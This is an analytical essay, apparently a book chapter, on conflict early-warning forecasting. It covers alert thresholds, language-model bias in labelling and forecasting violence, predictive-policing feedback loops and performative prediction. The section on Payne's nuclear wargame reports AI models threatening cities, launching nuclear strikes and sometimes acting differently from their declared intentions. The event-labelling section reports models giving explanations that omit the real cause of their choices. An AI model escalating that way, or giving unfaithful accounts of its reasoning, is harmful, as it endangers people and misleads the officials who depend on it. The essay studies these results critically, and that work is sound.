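The people who decide how to weigh misses against false alarms seldom bear the consequences. A ministry loses money and some credibility when it issues a false alarm, but villagers may die when it misses a threat. Suppose officials treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, while the villagers would treat it as 19 times as bad. The officials' threshold for a warning is then 20%, and the villagers' is 5%. When the risk is between 5% and 20%, the villagers would want a warning but do not get one.

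If an alert brings soldiers or an evacuation rather than food, false alarms harm the villagers too, and they might want a higher threshold than the ministry does. A single threshold for "conflict risk" therefore cannot suit both kinds of response.

VIEWS publishes its forecasts freely, so setting an alert threshold is up to its users. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to a UN-administered fund, names the British, German and Canadian governments among those users. It adds that, because of political sensitivities, the team rarely learns how governments use the forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check what balance between misses and false alarms those governments have chosen, or whether they have chosen one.

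A project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which aims to release money early to prevent food crises, may be an exception. PRIO says the project is trying to build the forecasts into the decision procedure automatically, as far as feasible. An automatic rule needs an explicit trigger, which people could inspect and dispute before a crisis. The communities at risk have so far had little part in such choices. PRIO rated its own project two out of five ("slight extent") on how far local and national actors had been involved in designing, checking or using its forecasts.

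Publishing the probability of several death tolls would let each user decide how heavily to weigh false alarms and missed crises. But public summaries often give a single number instead. In a press release on its forecasts for 2026, PRIO rounded death tolls to the nearest hundred and suggested that the results could help people on the ground decide where to direct attention and resources. A country with a 1% chance of 4,000 deaths and a 99% chance of none has an expected toll of 40, which rounds to zero.

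## Language models that read, forecast and advise on conflict

Most conflict forecasting models learn from tables of past violence, using a label and a loss function that their developers chose for the task, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text. Nobody trained ChatGPT to estimate the chance of at least 25 deaths in a district next month, but analysts can still ask it to sort reports of attacks, forecast violence or suggest a response to a crisis. Its answers depend partly on associations it learned in training about countries and armed groups, and these can outweigh the evidence in the question.

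### Expectations from web text and human ratings

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next word in vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. Suppose this text includes 1,000 sentences that begin "Fighting in Country A has", and 900 of them continue with "intensified". The model minimizes its error by giving "intensified" a probability of about 90%, whatever the date. But reporters mostly write about a war when it gets worse, so those 900 sentences might all come from one month in five. The model has learned how people write about Country A, which is a poor guide to how often violence there increases.

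Expectations about armed groups can form in the same way. If news stories usually describe soldiers as "conducting operations" and militias as "raiding villages", the word "soldiers" will make the label "battle" more likely, whatever the soldiers did.

Developers then tune the model on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Suppose raters compare the answer that a border clash is likely to lead to war with the answer that the situation is tense but both sides have reasons for restraint. The raters can't know how the clash will end, so most might prefer the second answer because it sounds balanced. Tuning would then favour that tone even for clashes that lead to war.

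*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that such tuning can serve some regions and groups worse than others. It also cites a 2025 study by Steinert and Kazenwadel on how ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths vary with the user's language. Two analysts who ask about the same attack in different languages could therefore get different estimates of the death toll.

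Outside researchers rarely know exactly what text a model was trained on or which answers its raters preferred. They have to infer the model's assumptions from its behaviour, which seldom shows whether those assumptions came from pretraining or tuning.

### Sorting reports of attacks

Entering thousands of reports into a database is slow, and language models could do much of the work. Muki and Owolabi tested how well models sort events into six categories, including battles and attacks on civilians. They used 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, drawn from ACLED's records for 2020 to 2024, with equal numbers involving state forces and other groups. Each model classified events from short descriptions.

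Four of the six models were general-purpose: Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo. Their labels matched ACLED's for 62% to 70% of the Cameroonian events and 65% to 79% of the Nigerian ones. In Cameroon, Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles (18.29%) as violence against civilians, but it never labelled any of the 362 attacks on civilians as a battle. Llama made the first mistake 35 times and never made the second. Mistral and OLMo also made the first mistake more often than the second, but the imbalance was smaller.

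Gemma sometimes mislabels battles as attacks on civilians. A forecasting model trained on its labels would therefore learn from too many such attacks, about 17% too many in the Cameroonian sample from this mistake alone. Human coders make the opposite error when they accept an army's account of a massacre and record it as a battle. Muki and Owolabi call battles "legitimate" violence and Gemma's mistake "false illegitimation", but ACLED's battle category does not indicate whether anyone broke the law, because soldiers can commit war crimes during a battle.

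Developers often try to correct such errors by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, but the effect was erratic. The table shows the share of Cameroonian battles that each model labelled as violence against civilians.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18.3% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama | 10.3% | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Mistral | 4.7% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
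| OLMo | 4.1% | 3.2% | 11.2% |

Examples helped Llama and harmed Mistral. OLMo improved slightly with three examples but became much worse with five. A team that tested only one model with one set of examples could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether examples help.

The researchers also changed words or phrases in descriptions of clear-cut events. Adding "violating human rights" changed the label in four of the six Cameroonian tests (66.7%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 96%). This is the study's most striking figure, but the six tests are pooled across all six models, so the researchers may have tried the phrase on only one event.

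Phrases tested more often had smaller effects. In Nigeria, where "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" were each tested 114 times, they changed 21% and 19% of labels, compared with 4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon, the same phrases changed 17% and 15%, hardly more than the 12% for neutral edits.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. "Violating human rights" suggests that the fighters harmed civilians, so a human coder might also reconsider the label "battle". Neutral edits are a cleaner test of instability, and in Cameroon they changed Llama's label 4 times out of 15. This instability gives whoever writes the first report some influence over the label. Adding "brutally" changed the label in 26% of 42 Cameroonian tests, although the word doesn't indicate who the victims were.

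An analyst who asked a model to explain its label would usually get a reason that left out the actual cause. When an edit changed Llama's label, the reason it gave also changed 98% of the time, but the new reason mentioned the edited words only 18% of the time. Mistral's new reasons mentioned them only 8% of the time.

Muki and Owolabi then fine-tuned two models, training them further on examples of the task, with 81,104 African events from ACLED. One model was based on Llama and the other on ConfliBERT, a smaller language model made for texts about political conflict. Both were 94% to 97% accurate. They rarely confused battles with attacks on civilians, and the few mistakes did not clearly favor either label. Edits to the wording seldom changed their labels.

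One result suggests that these models might work less well on ordinary news reports than on ACLED's event descriptions. The researchers examined which part of the text most influenced the ConfliBERT-based model in 20 events. In 12 it was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed", but in the other 8 it was a punctuation mark. The model may have learned some of ACLED's writing habits, which would help it only with ACLED's own descriptions.

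The study also reports that fine-tuning left a bias in favour of state forces. In Nigeria, both fine-tuned models applied the label "violence against civilians" to events involving state forces about 31 percentage points less often than to other events. The calculation compares different events, although Muki and Owolabi describe them as having "identical tactical contexts". The gap may exist because state forces committed fewer of the attacks on civilians in ACLED's data.

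The accuracy figures suggest that most of the 31-point gap was already present in ACLED's labels. A model that is 97% accurate makes about 30 mistakes in 1,000 events. With 500 events in each group, those mistakes can change the gap by at most six points, so the other 25 or so must come from the labels.

Comparing error rates is a better test, and the results are mixed. Among Nigerian events that ACLED had labelled as violence against civilians, Mistral's recall was 22.5 points lower for state forces than for other groups. The original Llama had no such gap, but it wrongly applied the label to other groups 17.7 points more often than to state forces. Fine-tuning reduced that difference to less than one point but made Llama's recall 6.6 points lower for state forces, which again favoured the state. None of these measures can detect bias in ACLED itself, because a model that reproduced a coder's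 mistake would count as correct.

The four general models had only three to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Muki and Owolabi chose small models because they are cheap and quick to run. Their paper cites studies in which ChatGPT labelled political text better than crowd workers and GPT-4 labelled it better than experts, so larger models might make fewer of these errors. The results are more relevant to an aid group that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to protect its informants.

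### Forecasting from a country's name

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether language models forecast less reliably for wars that the English-language press neglects. She measured press coverage in each of 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026 by dividing the number of English-language articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap.

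Nemkova called countries with a ratio of up to 2 "under-covered" and those above 10 "over-covered". The seven under-covered countries were Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. The over-covered countries were Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. Belarus and Poland are in that group because they have little violence, which raises their ratios. Ukraine had more articles than any other country, about 1.1 million, but its ratio was only 4.2 because it also had the most events.

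The test covered the last 30 months for each country, 660 cases in total. The forecaster had to predict whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of a recent baseline. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 cases. Nemkova gave two language models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, only the name of the country and the period to forecast. Llama answered yes in all 210 under-covered cases. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 over-covered cases, including the five where deaths did escalate. Nemkova concludes that the models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them.

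She also gave the models some evidence, and compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that had eleven measures of recent violence and did not know which country it was looking at. Her main score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the results for the under-covered wars, where 53 of the 210 cases were escalations:

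| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 25% | 100% | 0.403 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 25% | 100% | 0.403 |
| Llama with event counts | 30% | 40% | 0.342 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 22% | 60% | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 19% | 15% | 0.167 |
| Logistic regression | 29% | 64% | 0.400 |

A model that answers yes every month is useless for deciding when to act, because it gives the same warning in a quiet month as in the month before a massacre. But low press coverage is a doubtful explanation for this pattern. The country-by-country results imply that Llama also answered yes every month for Haiti, Mali, Palestine, Sudan, Ukraine and Israel, which had the highest coverage of all. GPT-4o missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia, which belongs to the middle group, and neither model caught any of the eight in Lebanon. Llama seems to have associated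 some countries with constantly worsening war, whether or not the press covered them well.

The comparison with the regression was also unequal, because the regression had a baseline figure among its inputs and had learned from 968 earlier cases, while the language models had neither. The baseline matters because, with a relative threshold, it determines whether the same 50 deaths count as an escalation. A model given only the country, Somalia, has little basis for answering differently for March and April unless its training data covered those months. Both models date from 2024, so their training data could not have covered the events of 2025.

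Nemkova acknowledges the difference in evidence but argues that the regression at least shows that the task is possible. That is uncertain for the under-covered wars, where the regression's precision and recall imply about 117 alerts, 34 of them correct. The same number of alerts placed at random would have caught about 30 escalations. The regression did clearly better than chance in the middle group. The paper's abstract says the regression beat both language models in every group, but Llama scored slightly higher on the under-covered wars by always answering yes, partly because F1 gives a respectable score to a forecast with no information.

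GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases and was right in 115, but this is weak evidence of how well it can predict escalation. Missing all five escalations is compatible with a true recall of up to about 50%, even if the five cases were independent, and they may not be, since four came from Iran. The yes-or-no format also hides any differences in the risk the model assigned to each case. A model that put the risk at 2% in Poland and 30% in Iran would answer no for both. Asking for probabilities would have shown whether GPT-4o could tell the two apart.

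The model's answers varied from month to month in some countries, but the variation was rarely informative. In Somalia, it predicted escalation about nine times and was right once, although escalations occurred in seven of the 30 months. Nigeria was an exception, with three correct warnings out of four.

For the second test, Nemkova added the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months. The regression still had more data, since it also included deaths and the most recent month. Across all 660 cases, F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. Both models improved slightly on the over-covered countries, where their F1 had been near zero.

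The evidence made Llama better on some measures and worse on others. Without it, Llama answered yes every time in the under-covered wars. With it, false alarms fell from 157 to about 49 and precision rose from 25% to 30%, but Llama missed 32 of the 53 escalations. An agency with a small budget might prefer the version with the evidence. GPT-4o's result is harder to defend because only about 8 of its 43 warnings were right, fewer than would be expected from random warnings. The effect also differed greatly between countries. With the event counts, GPT-4o caught all three escalations in Myanmar with five warnings, but it missed all seven in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

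In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 richer evidence, including a summary of recent news and weekly death counts for the past 12 weeks. With this evidence, GPT-4's average error in forecasting deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran, rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia and barely changed in Sudan. The paper also reports a large improvement for Israel, but the Israeli figures for GPT-4 with the evidence are identical to those for Llama 2 without it, so one set is probably a copying error.

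These results are a good reason to distrust a chatbot's answer to a bare question about next month's violence in a named country. They are much weaker evidence about a forecasting system built on a newer model that searches for current reports, reasons at length and states a probability. Nemkova did not test reasoning models in 2026, and neither study asked people to forecast the same cases, so the results can't show whether the best AI forecasters would match skilled human forecasters on these wars.

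### Advice in a simulated nuclear crisis

A model's predictions about an opponent's behavior can affect which options it recommends to officials. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied such predictions in 21 simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

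On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the declared one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the values, from −95 to 1,000, that Payne assigned them for scoring and analysis.

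The forecasts are the part of the experiment closest to early warning, and two of the three models made clearly biased ones. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, so an official who relied on it would have underestimated the threat. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points, which would have made the threat seem greater than it was. Claude's average forecast was off by only 6 points.

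A few missed nuclear moves can dominate the averages, because the values rise by about ten between most conventional options but by 100 or more between many nuclear ones. The game also included random accidents that replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. In one game, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose "Final Nuclear Warning". An accident then turned that warning into all-out nuclear war, so it would be harsh to count Gemini's forecast as a bad one.

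### Nuclear signals, threats and use

All 21 games included nuclear signalling, such as putting nuclear forces on alert or moving weapons forward, and both sides signalled in 95% of them. Payne also gives 95% for games with "tactical nuclear use", by which he means any option with a value of 450 or more. The option at 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities and involve no explosion.

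Payne notes that three strategic threats came without earlier nuclear use, so the share of games in which someone used a nuclear weapon may be somewhat below 95%. The overlap between threats and use matters most for Claude. It reached 450 or higher in 86% of its games, but in 10 of its 14 games, counting the two sides of a game against itself separately, its highest choice was exactly 850, the threat to destroy cities. Gemini reached 450 or higher in 79% of its games and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

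All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides feared a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which accidents then escalated to all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it rarely went beyond signalling and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 or higher in every game and won six of eight. The median of its highest choices rose from 175, the value for deploying tactical nuclear weapons, to 900.

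Payne suspects that tuning on human preferences explains GPT-5.2's restraint. Raters tend to reward answers that sound harmless and diplomatic, so the model may have acquired a general habit of avoiding escalation, which it abandoned when restraint meant certain defeat. Even then, it described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets. Payne had no access to the training process and accepts that other explanations are possible, including differences between the underlying models.

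The deadline may not have been the only cause of the change either, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. One described an enemy preparing a massive first strike and included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the players read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' content. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

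### How far the results apply to real advice

The game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side won outright if its territorial lead grew large enough, and if the game reached a deadline, the side with more territory won. If one side launched a full conventional assault (escalation value 80) and the other moved nuclear weapons forward (175), the second side gained territory without attacking. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result.

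This affects the finding, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming", that no model ever made a concession. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Payne suggests that training may have made concession harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But conceding also tended to lose territory, and the scenarios included repeated warnings that backing down would bring disaster. Changing the scoring so that both sides lost heavily from any nuclear use would help to distinguish these explanations.

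Payne had no human players, so his results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

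History is also an imperfect comparison. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, while the models often did so in the simulation. Payne thinks real leaders' fear for their own lives and countries may partly explain their restraint. He also points out that 80 years is a short record and that good luck may have made the taboo against nuclear use look stronger than it is.

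A more basic objection is that playing a leader differs from advising one. Payne's instructions described one leader as cautious and deliberative and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model that behaves recklessly in the second role may be following its instructions well. Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. This is fair evidence of differences between the models, since they all faced the same rules and character descriptions, but it doesn't show that any of them would recommend a nuclear strike to an official who asked for options.

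Payne says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he presents the simulation as a way to study how they reason. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer versions would soon replace the models he tested.

The change in GPT-5.2 still matters to anyone choosing an AI adviser. An agency that tested it only in open-ended scenarios would have approved it as cautious, and might then have used it in a crisis with a deadline. A test closer to real use would give a model the kind of question a staff officer asks, with and without time pressure, and record which options it lists, how it ranks them and which it leaves out. Experienced officers could answer the same questions for comparison. If a model regularly left out concessions, officials might never consider them, even if a person made the final decision.

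## When acting on a warning changes the next data

Governments and aid agencies act on some warnings, and their actions change the data used to train the next model. If an alert brings monitors to a district, they may record attacks that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so the district looks more dangerous the following year. When mediators respond to an alert and prevent an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm and the district seems safer than it was.

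Much of the evidence on extra observers comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to tell officers where to patrol.

### Two districts with the same risk

Districts A and B are equally violent. One monitoring team spends each week in one of them and has a 50% chance of recording an attack in either district. Nobody records attacks in the other district that week. By chance, the record starts with six attacks in A and four in B. The table shows the expected results after 100 weeks under different rules for choosing where the team goes.

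| Where the team goes | Weeks in A | Weeks in B | Record for A | Record for B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the higher count | 100 | 0 | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| In proportion to the counts | 60 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| By coin toss | 50 | 50 | 31 | 29 | 52% |

The true share is 50%. A team that always goes where the count is higher never visits B, so it can't discover that B is just as violent. A team that divides its time in proportion to the counts spends 60% of it in A and therefore finds 60% of its new attacks there, so the new data appear to confirm the old record. The coin toss works because it ignores the record, so the initial gap of two attacks matters less and less.

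Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the proportional rule as an urn with one ball for each recorded crime and a colour for each district. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When the districts have equal crime rates, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which depends only on the starting counts:

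long-run share of A ~ Beta(starting count in A, starting count in B)

With starting counts of six for A and four for B, A's share averages 60% but varies widely, and B ends up looking more dangerous in about a quarter of cases. With starting counts of 600 and 400, A's share almost always stays within a few percentage points of 60%, so a larger starting record makes the wrong answer more stable.

If the true rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols eventually go to B. On average, each visit to B adds slightly more to the record than a visit to A, which brings more visits to B. But if each district starts with 100 records and the officer makes one visit a day, it would take roughly 8,000 years for B to receive two thirds of the visits.

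The drift is much faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol, a widely used policing program that learns only from recent crimes. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. They used data from Oakland, California, where one area had 609 past drug incidents and another had 7. Estimated drug use suggested that the first area should receive 61% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

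The correction discards more records from places that police visit more often. Suppose officers make 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and find a crime on half of them. They record 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. The correction drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves an average of 4.5 records for each. Analysts can also keep every record and divide each place's total by its share of visits, which gives 45/0.9 = 50 and 5/0.1 = 50. In the simulations, patrols then settled around the correct shares. Neither method works if nobody visits B, and with only a few visits the estimate for B is very uncertain.

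Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports cannot remove the error completely. But if reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, their formula implies that the busier Oakland area would receive about 66% of patrols, much closer to the correct 61% than to 100%. This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. If they don't, their reports introduce the reporting bias that also affects news-based conflict data.

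### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime with an independent estimate of drug use. The estimate combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times more drug arrests than places outside them.

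Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. The algorithm was reproducing the bias in the police records. There was no feedback loop yet, because the simulated patrols did not affect the data.

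To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm increasingly predicted that most crime would occur in those places. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how much extra crime real patrols find.

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. Other critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people often use drugs away from home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure of it. She also cited research finding that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and said about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned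 possession.

Her best reply is that the loop doesn't depend on the estimate of drug use. If patrols add records wherever they go, even accurate data will become distorted. But this doesn't show how many records patrols add, which can only be measured with data from real police departments.

### What happened when police used the forecasts

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) point out that most predictive policing systems learn from crimes that victims report, such as burglary, rather than from arrests. They used a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target boxes, each 500 by 500 feet. Either an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

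Black, Latino and white people each made up a similar share of arrests on days when the algorithm chose the target boxes and days when it did not. Inside the boxes, arrests were about twice as high when the algorithm chose them, but so was recorded crime. The ratio of arrests to crimes did not differ significantly in two divisions, and in the third it fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

According to The Markup, PredPol's founders conducted this research, but the random assignment makes the comparison credible. It shows that the algorithm did not make the ethnic pattern of arrests noticeably worse than the analysts did, but not that either pattern was fair. Dividing arrests by recorded crime may hide part of the effect, because officers who find extra crimes raise both numbers. The trial also did not test whether records from one period's patrols distorted later forecasts.

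Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring the loop in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the crimes used for the forecasts, which changed the boxes shown on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare places of similar risk that did and did not appear on the maps.

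Where the boxes appeared, serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30% (about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3). Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunfire rose by just over 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49. Traffic incidents also appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker.

PredPol used both gunfire calls and most of those serious crimes as inputs. Patrols therefore raised a box's future score by increasing gunfire calls and lowered it by reducing serious crime. The fall in serious crime was five or six times as large as the rise in gunfire calls, so if the software gave them equal weight, a patrol probably lowered the next forecast. In a system that learned only from traffic stops or drug possession, a patrol might raise it.

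The listed boxes also changed over time. Over about nine months, 1,924 boxes appeared on the original list at least once. Nearly half were listed for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% for more than 100. Patrols could still have kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, even if the exact boxes changed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and found that police were spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

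Jabri had no data on where officers actually went. A fall in crime also does not show that the policing was fair. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell for white people but not for Black people, so the racial gap in arrests grew.

These findings apply to war only by analogy. Early warning systems do not control the news outlets and local organisations that supply most conflict data, so their feedback loop should be weaker than that of a police force that learns only from its own patrols. The risk is greater if an agency sends human rights monitors to districts with alerts and then adds their reports to the training data. ACLED's bulk addition of old events in South Sudan shows how much a single source can change a country's record, regardless of why that source collected the data.

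### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that change the outcome they forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the concept. It describes a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to the data, people act on its forecasts, and their actions change the data for the next round.

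Acting on a forecast can make it wrong or right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of each. A hospital that expects a patient to return soon after discharge may provide extra care, so the patient stays well. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which can cause the default. A warning of war could also help to cause a war if a state mobilises and its rival responds.

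A model's predictions can appear to improve when acting on them causes harm. Suppose a model gives 100 frail patients a 30% chance of surviving with surgery and 100 stronger patients an 80% chance. Surgeons then stop operating on anyone below 50%, and only 10 of the frail patients survive instead of 30. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, although 20 more patients die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that such models exist and warns against judging a deployed medical model by its predictive power alone.

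Checking calibration would reveal the problem in this example, because the model predicted 30% survival and only 10% survived. But the same paper shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. For example, if mediators visit every district with a forecast risk of 40% and conflict still breaks out in 40% of them, the forecasts were accurate but the visits probably did not help.

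Preventing crises can distort the data used to retrain a warning system. Suppose food prices soar in 100 districts every year, and without aid 40 of them have a hunger crisis. The system issues an alert for all 100, and an agency sends food to each, preventing 30 of the crises. The record now shows 10 correct alerts and 90 false alarms, although 30 of those 90 alerts correctly warned of crises that the aid prevented.

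A model retrained on that year's data would estimate the risk at 10%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the agency sends no food the following year, and 40 districts have a crisis. Retraining on that year's data then brings the alerts back. Over time, crises would average 25 a year, compared with 10 if the agency had sent food every year. A model that gave equal weight to all past years would change more slowly, but it would still eventually raise alerts in only about two years out of three.

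Retraining therefore weakens the signals that agencies act on successfully and preserves those they ignore. Sepsis models can have the same problem if an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis.

*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) makes the related argument that some apparent false alarms may point to real danger. Its model kept forecasting conflict in northeastern Nigeria after Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group, retreated in 2015. According to the paper, the retreat was a short-term trend and the long-term risk remained. But the paper does not measure whether responding to a warning prevented any violence, and an agency could use the same argument to excuse every false alarm. If an agency sends aid after 100 alerts and ten crises follow, the aid may have prevented some crises, or the risk may always have been 10% and the aid achieved nothing.

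The evidence on hunger is similarly indirect. The suspicion that IPC committees lower their ratings in expectation of aid remains unconfirmed. *CERES* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting acute food insecurity, lists feedback from early aid as a risk but does not measure it. The system only gives advice and is not directly connected to any funding or supply programme, but an agency that reads an alert and sends food still changes the outcome, just as an automatic trigger would. The system also publishes a running record of its accuracy, which will count a prevented crisis as an error if it compares alerts only with later hunger.

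### Random checks and records of responses

Agencies can limit the effect of extra observers by sending some of them to places without an alert. An agency might reserve 10 of every 100 monitoring visits for districts picked at random. Because it knows each district's chance of a visit, it can weight the results as Ensign and colleagues suggest. But ten visits are too few to reveal much about rare events. If each has a 5% chance of finding an unreported attack, all ten will find nothing about 60% of the time, so the agency would have to combine checks from many districts or months. Phone surveys would be cheaper, but they would miss places without phone coverage.

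To recognise successful warnings, developers need to know how people responded to them. In interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), forecasters said they needed feedback from decision-makers. One said that without it, they cannot know whether a forecast has caused harm. The VIEWS team seldom gets such feedback. A useful record would list each response, including decisions to do nothing, with its date, place and size, and whether the alert prompted it.

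Developers could then give the model this record as an input, but they would have to interpret it carefully because peacekeepers usually go to dangerous places. A model may learn that their arrival predicts violence and treat them as a cause of it. Leaving out every district that received help creates a different bias, because the remaining districts may be the ones where officials saw less danger or could not enter.

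A better approach is to estimate what would have happened without the response. Jabri's study suggests continuing to calculate forecasts for places where a change in the system means nobody receives them, then comparing those places with similar ones where people acted. Analysts can also compare cases just above and just below an alert threshold, as she did in a second test. If an agency can send mediators to only 30 of 60 districts with similar risk, it could choose the 30 by lottery. One round might not be enough, because if violence broke out in 9 of the districts without mediators and 4 of those with them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

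With an estimate of how well the response works, developers can correct the number of crises they use for training:

crises expected without a response = observed crises / (1 − share prevented)

In the hunger example, if aid prevents 75% of crises, 10 observed crises mean that 40 would have occurred without aid (10 / 0.25 = 40). If the aid really prevented only half of the crises, the correct figure would be 20, and the estimate of 40 would be twice as high as it should be. Developers should therefore store the observed and corrected figures separately, so they can redo the calculation when they have better evidence about the aid.

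## How a biased output reaches a crisis decision

A general or a minister rarely sees what a model produced. An analyst reads the output first and writes it up, a supervisor may shorten the text, and someone else briefs the person who decides. Any of them can catch an error, but they can also remove the signs that the output was doubtful. If they do, an output biased by missing reports or a poor label reaches the decision-maker as a plain statement of fact.

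### How doubt gets lost

A probability loses detail when someone turns it into a word or a colour on a map. US intelligence agencies use a standard scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 45% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. A massacre is therefore "unlikely" both in a district with a 21% risk and in one with a 44% risk. A minister who would send mediators at a risk of 30% can't tell from the word which district qualifies.

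The loss is greater when a conclusion depends on several steps. Suppose an analyst suspects that a ship is carrying weapons parts. She has to be right that a cargo list belongs to this ship, that a vague entry on it refers to a certain machine part, and that the buyer wants the part for weapons. If each step has a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The standard scale calls that "unlikely", even though each step is "likely". Depending on where the steps fall within the "likely" range, the conclusion's chance of being right can be anywhere from 17% to 51%. But if every reader treats the previous "likely" as settled, the commander will hear that the ship is likely to be carrying weapons parts.

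Language models make this worse because they usually answer in fluent sentences without a probability. They can also put a doubtful answer into the format of an official report. Readers trust that format because producing it used to take a trained analyst, who would normally have checked the sources. With a chatbot, an analyst can produce the same headings and phrases without checking them.

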